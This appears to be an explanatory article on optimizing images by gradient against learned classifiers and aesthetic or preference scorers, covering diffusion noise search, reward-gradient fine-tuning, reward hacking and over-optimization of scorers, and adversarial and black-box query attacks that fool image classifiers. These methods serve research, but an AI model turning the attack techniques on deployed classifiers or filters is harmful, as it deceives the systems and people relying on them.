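# Optimizing images by gradient against learned classifiers and aesthetic scorers

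## Learned scorers and the places where an image can be optimized against them

Gradient-based image optimization changes an image, or the model that makes it, in many small steps to raise a score that a neural network assigns to the image. The network may be a classifier, which scores the probability that a picture shows a dog, for example, or an aesthetic scorer, which predicts how highly people would rate the picture. Both are differentiable, so an optimizer can compute how a slight change in any pixel would affect the score, make the changes that raise it, and repeat. Researchers use the method to visualize what a classifier responds to, to steer image generators toward a label or text, and to retrain generators using predicted human ratings. The pictures often improve, but sometimes the score keeps rising while they become garish or repetitive. Researchers disagree about how much of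 this the gradient itself causes.

### How a scorer comes by its numbers

A *learned scorer* is any trained network that assigns a number to an image. The simplest example is an image classifier, which is trained on photographs paired with labels from a fixed list. ImageNet, the standard collection, has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The network outputs one value per category, and a formula called softmax converts these values into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct label. After training, the probability of any one label can serve as a score.

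CLIP, a network that matches images to text, doesn't need a fixed list of labels. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs that they collected from the internet. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for a text. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (32,768 in their case) and adjusts both networks to raise the similarity between the vectors of the N true pairs and lower it for the N² − N mismatched ones. Any sentence can then act as a label, because the similarity between its vector and an image's vector measures how well the two match. CLIP equalled the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a classifier trained on all of ImageNet's training examples, without using any of those examples. Many later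 scorers of beauty and preference take CLIP's image vectors, called CLIP features, as input.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is a linear model that multiplies each CLIP feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes how LAION, a group that publishes large image datasets, asked people to rate how much they liked images on a scale from 1 to 10 and fitted the model to their answers. The data for version 2 comprised 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) points out that the predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so a picture of a teapot gets the same score whether the user asked for a teapot or a raccoon. The predictor also influenced the generators that people later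 optimized against it. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, trained it on images that the predictor had scored at 5 or above.

Other scorers learn from choices instead of ratings. A person looks at two images for the same prompt and picks one. Let s(c, x) be the score of image x for prompt c. Training takes

P(x₁ beats x₂) = exp s(c, x₁) / [exp s(c, x₁) + exp s(c, x₂)]

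as the predicted probability that the person picks x₁, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Dividing top and bottom by exp s(c, x₁) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp[s(c, x₂) − s(c, x₁)]), so only the difference between the two scores matters. The data therefore fix how images for one prompt rank against each other. They give a score no meaning on its own, and they constrain very little about images unlike the ones people compared.

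HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward all follow this recipe and differ mainly in whose choices they use. Wu, Hao and colleagues (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023) built HPSv2 by further training CLIP on 798,090 choices that 57 hired contractors made among real photographs and the output of nine generators. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) built a web app where people typed their own prompts and chose between the results. Retraining a large CLIP model on 583,747 of these examples took less than an hour on eight graphics processors. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*ImageReward*, 2023) built ImageReward from BLIP, a different image-and-text network, using 136,892 comparisons by trained annotators.

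On choices held out from training, the preference scorers do about as well as people. HPSv2 picked the preferred image 83.3% of the time on its own test set, where one annotator agreed with another 78.1% of the time and with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. PickScore reached 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for human judges, though the judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the prompt's writer had in mind. The LAION predictor is less consistent, scoring 76.8% on the HPSv2 test but 56.8% on PickScore's, the same as random guessing. All these figures come from images that generators ordinarily produce, so they are weak evidence of how well the scorers judge images optimized for a high score.

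### The score and the true aim

The *true aim* is what the scorer stands in for, such as whether a picture shows a raccoon or whether people would like it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) calls the score an imperfect proxy and defines reward hacking as optimization of the proxy that degrades performance on the true objective. *Exploitation* is a slightly broader term for raising the score through the scorer's errors while the picture gets no better, or gets worse, by the true aim.

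In *over-optimization*, the score and progress toward the true aim rise together for a while, then progress levels off and reverses as the score keeps climbing. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, saw something like this when they trained a generator against the LAION predictor. The images improved at first but ended up nearly all alike. Exploitation can begin at the first step, with no early improvement, if the quickest way to a higher score is a change that no viewer would notice.

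The true aim is less definite than these definitions suggest, because people disagree about pictures. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the Pick-a-Pic choices to fit a separate reward for each of 631 users. A lower measured error also doesn't always mean a better scorer. Schuhmann reports that some more complex networks predicted the ratings slightly more accurately than the linear model, but LAION adopted the linear model because its rankings looked better to the people building it.

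### Two gradients from one network

A color image of 512 by 512 pixels is a list of 786,432 numbers, three per pixel. Write x for that list and ψ for the scorer's weights. Training the scorer uses the gradient of its prediction error with respect to ψ: the images stay as they are and the weights move. Optimizing an image uses the gradient of the score with respect to x, so the weights stay as they are and the image moves:

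x ← x + η ∇ₓ s(x),

where η is a small step size. Backpropagation, the algorithm that applies the chain rule backward through a network layer by layer, computes either gradient. What differs is the source of correction. In training, human labels enter at every step and push back against the scorer's mistakes. In image optimization no human judgment enters at all, and the optimizer will climb a mistake as readily as a success. With the LAION predictor the climb has a simple description. Because the model is linear, the search looks for pixels whose CLIP features lie as far as possible along one fixed direction.

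Anyone who can compute this gradient has *gradient access*. Someone who can only submit images and see their scores has *query access*, and has to search by trial and error. The simplest such search is *best-of-n*, which generates n images and keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to select the best of 100 images, some generated from lightly reworded prompts. Human judges preferred the selected image to a random image from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time.

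### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most current methods work through a *diffusion model*, a generator that turns random noise into an image in many small steps. To train one, a developer takes a real image x₀, picks a noise level t at random, and mixes in random noise ε to get xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, where αₜ shrinks and σₜ grows as t rises. The network receives xₜ, t and a text description c. Training reduces the squared difference between the noise the network predicts and ε.

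Generation runs in the other direction:

1. Draw pure noise, x_T.
2. Have the network predict the noise ε̂ in the current xₜ.
3. Remove it, which gives a rough estimate of the finished image: x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜε̂) / αₜ.
4. Mix the predicted noise back in at a slightly lower level, and return to step 2.

The procedure typically takes fifty rounds. Early estimates are blurry, and detail appears in later rounds. This version draws random noise only once, at the start, so the finished image is a fixed function G(x_T, c, θ) of the starting noise x_T, the text c and the generator's weights θ. The generator also supplies an *image prior*, which is anything that keeps a search near plausible images.

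### One prompt, four searches

Given the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", one of the test cases Clark and colleagues used, Stable Diffusion draws starting noise x_T, runs 50 steps and returns a mediocre image. The LAION predictor gives this image the score s(G(x_T, c, θ)), where c represents the prompt and θ the model's weights. The chain rule can carry the gradient of that score back to the finished pixels, a half-finished image, the starting noise or the weights, and an optimizer can change any of these.

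The most direct way to optimize the raccoon image is to change its pixels after it has been generated. The scorer stays fixed, and the generator is no longer used. Each step takes little compute, since it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the scorer, but the picture can drift away from plausible images unless the optimizer adds a penalty to prevent this. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) warns that pixel gradients can raise a classifier's score without visibly changing what an image shows.

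Wallace and colleagues preferred to search over the starting noise, x_T, while keeping the prompt, weights and scorer fixed. Each round generates a complete image, scores it, backpropagates the gradient through all the denoising steps and slightly adjusts x_T. The main obstacle is memory. Storing the intermediate results of 50 steps would take nearly a terabyte, so they used an invertible form of diffusion that reconstructs those results during the backward pass. When Clark and colleagues ran 20 rounds of a similar search, generation became about 60 times slower than normal. In *ReNO*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) switched to generators that need only one denoising step, which cut the time per image to between 20 and 50 seconds, from 10 to 40 minutes with earlier methods.

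A search over noise also has to keep the noise typical. A random Gaussian vector of d numbers almost always has a length close to √d, and the generator was trained almost entirely on noise of about that length, so noise of another length may give a poor image. Wallace and colleagues rescale the vector to its original length after every round. Eyring and colleagues add the term (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2 to the score, where ε is now the starting noise. This term is largest when the noise has length √(d − 1).

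*Guidance* adjusts the half-finished image during denoising, while the starting noise and the weights stay fixed. In the common version, the scorer rates the rough estimate x̂₀ at each step, and a multiple of the gradient with respect to xₜ is added to the noise prediction. The raccoon needs only one run of 50 steps, each with an extra forward and backward pass, whereas a search over noise needs dozens of complete runs. But the gradient is less accurate, because the early estimates are blurry and may differ a good deal from the finished image.

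*Reward-gradient fine-tuning* changes the generator's weights while the scorer stays fixed. The prompts and starting noise vary between training steps. Clark and colleagues used 45 common animal names as prompts. They generated images four at a time, scored them with the LAION predictor, and used the gradient to update small matrices added alongside the original weights. Two thousand steps, or 8,000 images, took about an hour and a half on four of Google's TPU chips, and their larger runs on human-preference scorers took eight hours on sixteen. After fine-tuning, generating an image takes exactly as much compute as it did before. In a similar run with HPSv2 as the scorer, the new style also appeared in images of subjects outside the list of animals.

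### Searching every time or storing the search

A search over pixels, noise or denoising steps starts afresh with each image and leaves the generator unchanged. Fine-tuning is done once, and the generator keeps the result. By a rough count, training on 8,000 images takes about as much compute as 130 noise searches that each use 60 times the normal amount, so a service that makes thousands of pictures has an obvious reason to fine-tune. But if training exploits a weakness in the scorer, the resulting errors can carry over to later images, including images for prompts that no one scored.

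The place of the search does not settle its timing, however. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, trained an add-on network that takes the starting noise and outputs a correction to it, while the generator itself stays frozen. The search over noise then happens once, in training. Their scorer was a blend of ImageReward, PickScore, CLIP and a later version of HPSv2. They judged the results with GenEval, an automatic benchmark of whether the requested objects appear with the right number, color and position. On SANA-Sprint, a fast generator running in a single step, they measured:

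| Method | Seconds per image | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Noise search stored in an add-on network | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-n | 15 | 0.79 |
| Noise search repeated for each image (ReNO) | 30 | 0.81 |

Storing the search in an add-on network kept a little under half of the gain and took a hundredth of the time. Without any search, the generator scored 0.70 on GenEval. Fine-tuning its own weights on the same blend of scorers lowered that to 0.67, and when the generator ran in four steps, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.62. Eyring and colleagues attribute these drops to reward hacking. Their add-on network is penalized for large corrections and can only pick among images that the frozen generator could already make, whereas fine-tuning can move the generator toward images it would never have produced.

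## What a gradient tells an optimizer that a score does not

In the SANA-Sprint comparison, best-of-n came close to the noise search even though it used no gradient. Over the raw pixels of an image, the gradient search would do far better, because one gradient step can raise a score by more than the best of all the random steps of equal length that any computer could ever try. The value of a gradient therefore depends heavily on the space being searched, and a linear score is simple enough to show why with exact numbers.

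### One evaluation under each kind of access

Let n be the number of coordinates in an image x. With query access, one evaluation returns a single number, s(x). With gradient access, it also returns

∇s(x) = (∂s/∂x₁, ∂s/∂x₂, …, ∂s/∂xₙ),

which is the slope of the score in every coordinate. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has n = 150,528.

Computing all 150,528 slopes takes only a few times as much work as computing one score. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the work of the optimization theorist Yurii Nesterov, explains why. A network computes its score through a long list of simple operations such as additions and multiplications. Backpropagation goes through that list once in reverse and does a fixed amount of work for each operation, however many inputs there are. For example, each slope of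 the product of n numbers is the product of the other n − 1 numbers, so computing the slopes one at a time takes about n² multiplications. Backpropagation reuses partial products and needs only a small multiple of n.

Textbooks and surveys differ slightly on how many times more computation a gradient takes than a score. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives a typical factor of two to three and a guaranteed maximum of six, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives four to five. Memory is the bigger obstacle, and Wallace and colleagues ran into it when they searched over starting noise.

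### The linear case

Suppose the score is s(x) = w·x, where w holds one fixed weight for each coordinate. The gradient is then w at every point. Let the optimizer move the image by a step δ of fixed length r. The score rises by

w·δ = r‖w‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the step and w. The largest possible gain is r‖w‖, for a step exactly along w, and one gradient evaluation is enough to find it.

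With query access, the optimizer could try random steps of length r and keep the best. In a space of high dimension, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to w. The value of cos θ averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 1/388 here. The best of N tries gains about

√(2 ln N / n)

of the maximum. For a million tries this comes to 1.4%, and even that is slightly generous. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a better formula for the largest of N draws from a normal distribution. It puts the best of a million at 4.87 standard deviations, so the gain is nearer 1.25%. To reach 10% of the maximum, ln N would have to be n/200, or about 753, which makes N larger than 10³²⁰.

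This poor result comes mostly from trying changes at random, rather than from being limited to queries. A better plan is to submit the starting image x and then n more images, each with a different coordinate raised by a small amount h. For a linear score, [s(x + heᵢ) − s(x)]/h is exactly wᵢ, where eᵢ is the unit vector for coordinate i, so n + 1 queries recover the entire gradient.

The optimizer can also make useful progress with fewer queries. It can measure the slope along m random, mutually perpendicular directions, then step along their sum, weighting each direction by its slope. This uses every measurement, unlike best-of-N, which keeps only one result. The step gains about √(m/n) of the maximum, so 1,505 directions are enough for 10%.

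| Search on a linear score with 150,528 coordinates | Evaluations | Share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | 1, with a backward pass | 100% |
| Slope of every coordinate, from queries | 150,529 | 100% |
| Slopes along 1,505 random directions | 1,506 | about 10% |
| Best of a million random steps | 1,000,000 | about 1.25% |

### From linear scores to smooth ones

If a scorer is smooth, meaning that its slopes change gradually, n + 1 queries close together still give a good estimate of the gradient. *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of that estimate by βh√n/2, where h is the spacing between queries and β limits how fast the gradient can change. A smaller h reduces the error, at least until rounding interferes. An optimizer with query access can therefore run any gradient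 method on estimated gradients, using n + 1 queries for each one, so access to the true gradient reduces the number of queries by at most a factor of about n.

For convex functions, which are shaped like a bowl, even a cleverer method mostly can't avoid that factor. Suppose the lowest point lies within a distance of about R and the optimizer has to get within ε of the lowest value. With gradients, it needs on the order of √(βR²/ε) evaluations. Wu and colleagues prove that a deterministic method using only exact values needs on the order of n times as many, over a moderate range of accuracy. Gasnikov and colleagues report a lower bound with the same factor for randomized methods, and *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026) extends the study of such methods to convex functions that may have sharp corners.

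These theorems describe the worst function in a class, though, and learned scorers are not convex. A real scorer may respond strongly to far fewer than n directions. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) replaces n in the bound on evaluations with a smaller "effective dimension" when the function has suitable structure. MeZO, a method that fine-tunes language models without backpropagation, works even though the worst-case bound implies a billion times as many evaluations for a model with a billion weights. Gasnikov and colleagues hypothesize that low effective dimension explains this. The factor of n is therefore best read as applying when nothing is known about which directions matter to a scorer, and someone who knows them can use fewer evaluations.

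### How tiny changes add up

When the limit is on each pixel's change instead of the total length of the step, the possible gain in score grows with the number of pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, consider a linear score whose n weights have average size m, and let each coordinate change by at most ε. The best step moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each coordinate adds a little, and the total gain is εmn.

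On a 224 by 224 image with color values from 0 to 1, an ε of 1/255 is one brightness level in ordinary 8-bit storage, and the gain is about 590m. Switching 590 well-chosen color values from fully off to fully on would raise the score by the same amount, but a viewer would see those as colored specks, while a change of one level everywhere is practically invisible. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by only about 1.5m when the weights are similar in size.

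Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same calculation to work on them. They took one step along the sign of the gradient, with ε = 0.007, and changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. On handwritten digits they used a larger ε of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable. The error rate of a linear classifier for 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%, and that of a deep network for all ten digits reached 89.4%. The pattern they added to the 3s and 7s did not look related to the difference between the two digits. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still failed on 86% to 90% of the digits altered using the gradient. This is expected from the geometry, because random noise rarely lines up with the gradient.

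The linear case also separates useful gains from exploitation. Suppose the true aim is itself linear, v·x, and the scorer has learned w = v + e, where e is its error and is perpendicular to v. Then a share ‖e‖²/‖w‖² of the score gained by a step along w comes from the error. Good accuracy on ordinary images doesn't guarantee that this share is small, because e can be large along the many directions in pixel space where those images barely vary while e·x stays small on the test images. An optimizer that recovers w from queries steps in the same direction and gets the same share of its gain from error, but it needs more queries than one that is given the gradient.

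The linearity argument fits real networks less well than those results suggest. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they apply a different linear formula in each region of input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed exactly where these regions begin and end along the line from an image to its gradient-sign counterpart. Both images would lie in one region if the argument held literally, but the line crossed many. On a normally trained digit network, it crossed them about 1.36 times as densely as a line in a random direction. The gradient at the starting image also differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250% on average, so it was a poor guide to the rest of the path.

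A linear scorer is not always easy to fool. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers resisted adversarial examples, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that a small change can fool a linear classifier only if the score |w·x| is small compared with ‖w‖. A rival explanation relies less on linearity. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for a simple artificial dataset, any model's ordinary error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest mistake. Under this explanation, a classifier that makes even a few mistakes has one close to most inputs, and a gradient is just an efficient way to find it.

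An optimizer can handle the nonlinearity by taking short steps and computing a new gradient after each. In the ImageNet tests of *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), a method that did this changed the classifier's label for 99.9% of images, using 20 gradient evaluations per image. That is still very few, though a linear score would need only one.

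### Estimating a gradient or borrowing one

Most published counts of how many queries it takes to replace a gradient come from research on fooling classifiers. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier used in several of these studies, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three color channels, which makes 268,203 coordinates. Estimating a single gradient with two queries per coordinate, one on either side of its current value, takes 536,406 queries. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that an early method of this kind averaged more than two million queries per image on ImageNet.

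Later methods nudge all the pixels at once in random directions, then average those directions, weighted by the resulting changes in score, to get a rough estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used such estimates to make Inception-v3 assign a randomly chosen wrong label while no color value moved by more than 0.05. They succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries for the entire search, about a fiftieth of the number needed to estimate a single gradient pixel by pixel. This is possible because, as the linear case shows, a rough estimate built from a small fraction of the directions captures a useful part of the gain, and the score only has to pass a threshold.

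The 20 evaluations in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* are not directly comparable with the 11,550, because that study had an easier task in which any wrong label counted as a success. It allowed its query-only methods up to 10,000 queries per image for the same task. Gradient access still needed far fewer evaluations, but the margin was much smaller than n. Ilyas and colleagues mention a commercial image-classification service that charged $2.40 per thousand queries, so 11,550 queries would have cost less than $30.

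Someone without gradient access can also use the gradient of a similar scorer. In the linear case, if the substitute's weight vector makes an angle φ with the real one, a step along the substitute's gradient achieves a fraction cos φ of the maximum gain. Even a cosine of 0.1 gives the same gain as 1,506 well-chosen queries, without querying the real scorer.

There is good evidence that scorers trained for the same task share some of their errors. Goodfellow and colleagues altered digits to fool a deep network and tested other classifiers on them. When a linear classifier was also wrong, it predicted the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular examples and so behaves much less linearly, the figure was 54.3%. They attribute this overlap to different networks learning similar weights when trained on the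 same task.

Ilyas and colleagues note that images made with gradients from a substitute model often fail on the intended classifier, especially when the goal is one specific wrong label. Borrowing gradients may work better between aesthetic and preference scorers than between unrelated classifiers, since the LAION predictor, HPSv2 and PickScore all build on CLIP. Building on the same model is a reason to expect their errors to overlap, though it doesn't show by how much.

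### Best-of-n in a better space

Random tries do much better when they are complete images from a generator. If the scores of a generator's images for one prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 10,000 averages about 3.9 and the best of a million about 4.9, so each hundredfold increase in compute raises the best score by less than the one before.

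Random pixel steps follow the same arithmetic, but their standard deviation in score is only 1/388 of the gain from a gradient step of the same length, and each step looks like faint static. Images from a generator can differ in the subject's pose, composition and lighting, so a standard deviation between them reflects differences that people notice. This helps explain why human judges usually preferred the image that PickScore had picked out of 100. The generator has already done most of the search for directions that matter, so a gradient has less to add, which may partly explain the narrow gap on SANA-Sprint.

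Best-of-n also has a built-in limit. However high the score of a particular image, choosing the best of n makes that image at most n times as likely as it was before. An image that the generator produces once in a billion draws turns up at most once in ten million when n is 100. The standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the usual formula for best-of-n is

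ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 3.6 for n = 100 and 12.8 for a million. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this formula with exact calculations and finds cases where the true divergence levels off while the formula keeps rising. Best-of-n can still exploit a scorer, but only through errors that show up in the generator's own images often enough for one of n draws to include them. A gradient search over pixels has no such restriction.

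### When there is no useful gradient

Some inputs, such as text prompts, don't allow small changes. A prompt consists of words from a fixed list, with nothing halfway between "raccoon" and "teapot". A network represents words as vectors, so an optimizer can compute a gradient with respect to those vectors, but a step along it generally ends at a point that matches no word. Prompt searches therefore often try different wordings instead.

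Gasnikov and colleagues point out that backpropagation needs a record of the operations that produced the score, which a physical measurement doesn't supply. Human judgment doesn't supply one either, so an optimizer can only ask people for ratings, and those ratings are noisy. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013) shows that an optimizer working on n variables needs on the order of n/ε² rounds to reach accuracy ε if it can evaluate two points under the same random conditions, as when one rater scores both images. If the conditions change with every evaluation, the number of rounds grows at least with n². A learned scorer replaces slow, noisy human ratings with a score whose gradient takes little compute, but it also introduces its own errors.

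A gradient can also exist and be zero. If a classifier returns only its top label, a small change to the image usually leaves the output unchanged. Ilyas and colleagues instead measured how well a label survived random changes to the image, which gave them a graded score to optimize. The median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 2.7 million. Probabilities cause a milder version of the problem. When a two-way classifier gives a label the probability p, the slope of p with respect to the network's raw output is p(1 − p), which is almost zero when p is close to 0 or 1. For this reason, optimizers commonly use the raw output or the logarithm of p.

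Long chains of computation can make a gradient too large, too small or too erratic to use. The chain rule multiplies the effects of all the steps. If each of 50 steps magnifies a small change by 1.2, the whole chain magnifies it about 9,000 times, and if each step shrinks it to 0.8 of its size, about 1/70,000 of it is left. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with a simulated walking robot. The objective, averaged over random runs, was a smooth function of the controller's weights, but the variance of the gradients from individual runs grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps, so averaging them soon became impractical. Estimates that use only scores avoid this, since a bounded score keeps the estimate bounded, but they still get worse as the number of dimensions grows.

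Developers often clip exploding gradients, or cap their length. *PIPPS* (2019) warns that clipping prevents huge steps but doesn't repair a direction that has become essentially random. A diffusion model's chain of 50 denoising steps could have this problem, but only if the steps tend to magnify small differences. Metz and colleagues did not test a diffusion model. One-step generators avoid most of the risk because they remove most of the chain.

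## Feature visualization and adversarial patterns

Researchers use feature visualization to study a classifier. They pick one part of the network and search by gradient over raw pixels for the image that activates it most strongly. No generator keeps the search near plausible images, so the results show what a scorer's gradient produces on its own and how much a researcher has to add before people can make sense of the images.

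### Climbing from noise

A *unit* is one of the values that a network computes on the way from an image to its output. In an image classifier, units in early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, units in later layers respond to parts of objects, and each unit in the last layer stands for one class. The idea of studying units through their favorite images comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for bars of light at certain positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, survey the equivalent method for artificial networks, *activation maximization*, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009:

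1. Choose a unit and keep the network's weights fixed. Write a(x) for the unit's activation on image x.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Compute the gradient of a with respect to every pixel and take a small step, x ← x + η∇a(x).
4. Repeat until the activation reaches a chosen level or the steps run out.

For a class unit, the researcher can maximize either the raw output aᵢ or its softmax probability. The logarithm of that probability is aᵢ − log Σⱼ exp aⱼ, so a search can increase it by raising the chosen class's output or by lowering the others. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use the raw output because a high probability doesn't show that the unit itself is strongly active. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the probability because an image that maximizes the raw output for "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" too, in which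 case it doesn't show what distinguishes the hartebeest unit.

With either target, the plain search usually produces noise. The survey shows an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but that looks to a person like nothing but fine colored noise. Zhu and Cangelosi explain that the gradient often has large components at high spatial frequencies, meaning rapid changes from one pixel to the next, whereas photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Many tiny pixel changes then add up to a large activation, as they do for a linear score.

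Researchers therefore add a penalty R(x) that is large for implausible images, and look for

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)],

where λ sets how much activation they will give up for a more plausible picture. They can subtract the gradient of R at each step, or apply an operation r, such as a slight blur, and step from the result: x ← r(x) + η∇a(x). The second version also works when r has no usable gradient.

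### Adversarial examples and fooling images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from photographs instead of noise. They looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f give a chosen wrong label l:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel value kept between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimized c|r| plus the classifier's loss for label l, using a gradient method called L-BFGS, and adjusted c to find a small change that still switched the label. They succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied, and called the results *adversarial examples*. AlexNet, an early deep ImageNet classifier, labeled the altered photographs "ostrich" after an average change of 0.0065 per color value, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in ordinary storage.

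Random noise has to be much larger than an adversarial change to reduce a classifier's accuracy as much. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool a network with 200 units in each hidden layer also fooled a separately trained one with 100 units 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise never did.

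Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found images that people can't recognize but that networks classify with near certainty. They had hoped to produce recognizable images, and called these ones *fooling images*. Most of the experiments used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. The algorithm kept the best image found so far for each class, picked one of these champions at random, mutated it, and used the network to score the result for every class. The new image replaced the champion of any class in which it scored higher.

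This search had two versions. One mutated pixel values directly, and the other mutated a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its color. The network combines functions such as sines and Gaussians, so a single mutation can change a repeated or symmetrical pattern across the entire image.

| Search | Scorer | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution on pixels | Digit classifier | 200 | 99.99% |
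| Evolution on patterns | Digit classifier | 200 | 99.99% |
| Evolution on pixels | AlexNet | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Evolution on patterns | AlexNet | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Random mutation of pixels did much worse on AlexNet than on the digit classifier, as expected given that the ImageNet images had 196,608 pixel values and a digit has 784. It still produced images for 45 of the 1,000 classes with at least 99% confidence. Changing the search space made up most of the difference, bringing confidence to 88%, about what AlexNet gives real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent on the pixels and stopped it when confidence reached 99.99%. Fooling a classifier therefore doesn't require its gradient, but the gradient made it much easier in the full pixel space.

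Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used the same kind of pattern-generating network to produce images, including some of recognizable objects, by choosing the parents of each new generation. AlexNet's top label for these objects often matched the visitors' names for them. When a classifier's scores determined the selection instead, the images were mostly unrecognizable. This comparison suggests that the scorer contributed more to the unrecognizable results than the space of possible images or the lack of a gradient, though the two projects also differed in other ways.

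Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the classifiers by retraining them with fooling images as an extra class. For digits, 15 rounds made no difference, and evolution still produced images that scored 99.99%. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images, including recognizable ones, in the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of the pattern generator, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against a different kind of search.

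### What each image prior removes

Blurring the image after every step removes fine static but also sharp edges. A penalty on *total variation*, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels, avoids this. Static has differences everywhere, so its penalty is large, while the penalty for one sharp edge is no larger than for a gradual change of the same height. *Jitter* shifts the image randomly before each step, and many researchers also rotate and rescale it. A pattern has to excite the unit under all these changes, which eliminates patterns that work only at an exact alignment with the pixel grid. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, compared several priors and judged total variation alone to be as good as total variation with jitter.

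All these priors act locally, and the resulting pictures tend to contain fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. Each gradient step both strengthens existing ostriches and starts new ones, because either change raises the activation. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the repetition by updating pixels near the center more often. They also started the search from an average of 15 similar training photographs instead of noise. For the bell pepper unit, different starting averages produced separate pictures of red peppers, green peppers on the plant and peppers on a cutting board.

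A *Fourier parameterization* describes an image as a sum of waves, and the optimizer adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert introduced it in 2017, with extra weight on the low frequencies. Fel, Boissin and colleagues explain in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) that this method can still produce any image. Each step changes coarse structure more than fine detail, which builds up only if the gradient consistently favors it. The method worked on older classifiers with about a dozen random transformations, but it failed on newer ones, where Fel and colleagues found that the optimized images contained far more high-frequency energy than photographs.

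A generator network is a much stronger prior because it limits the search to images the network can produce. In the version described in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, a generator G turns a code h of 4,096 numbers into an image, and the search adjusts the code to maximize a(G(h)). Colors and overall structure improve greatly, but the images for each unit look alike and resemble the validation photographs that activate the unit most.

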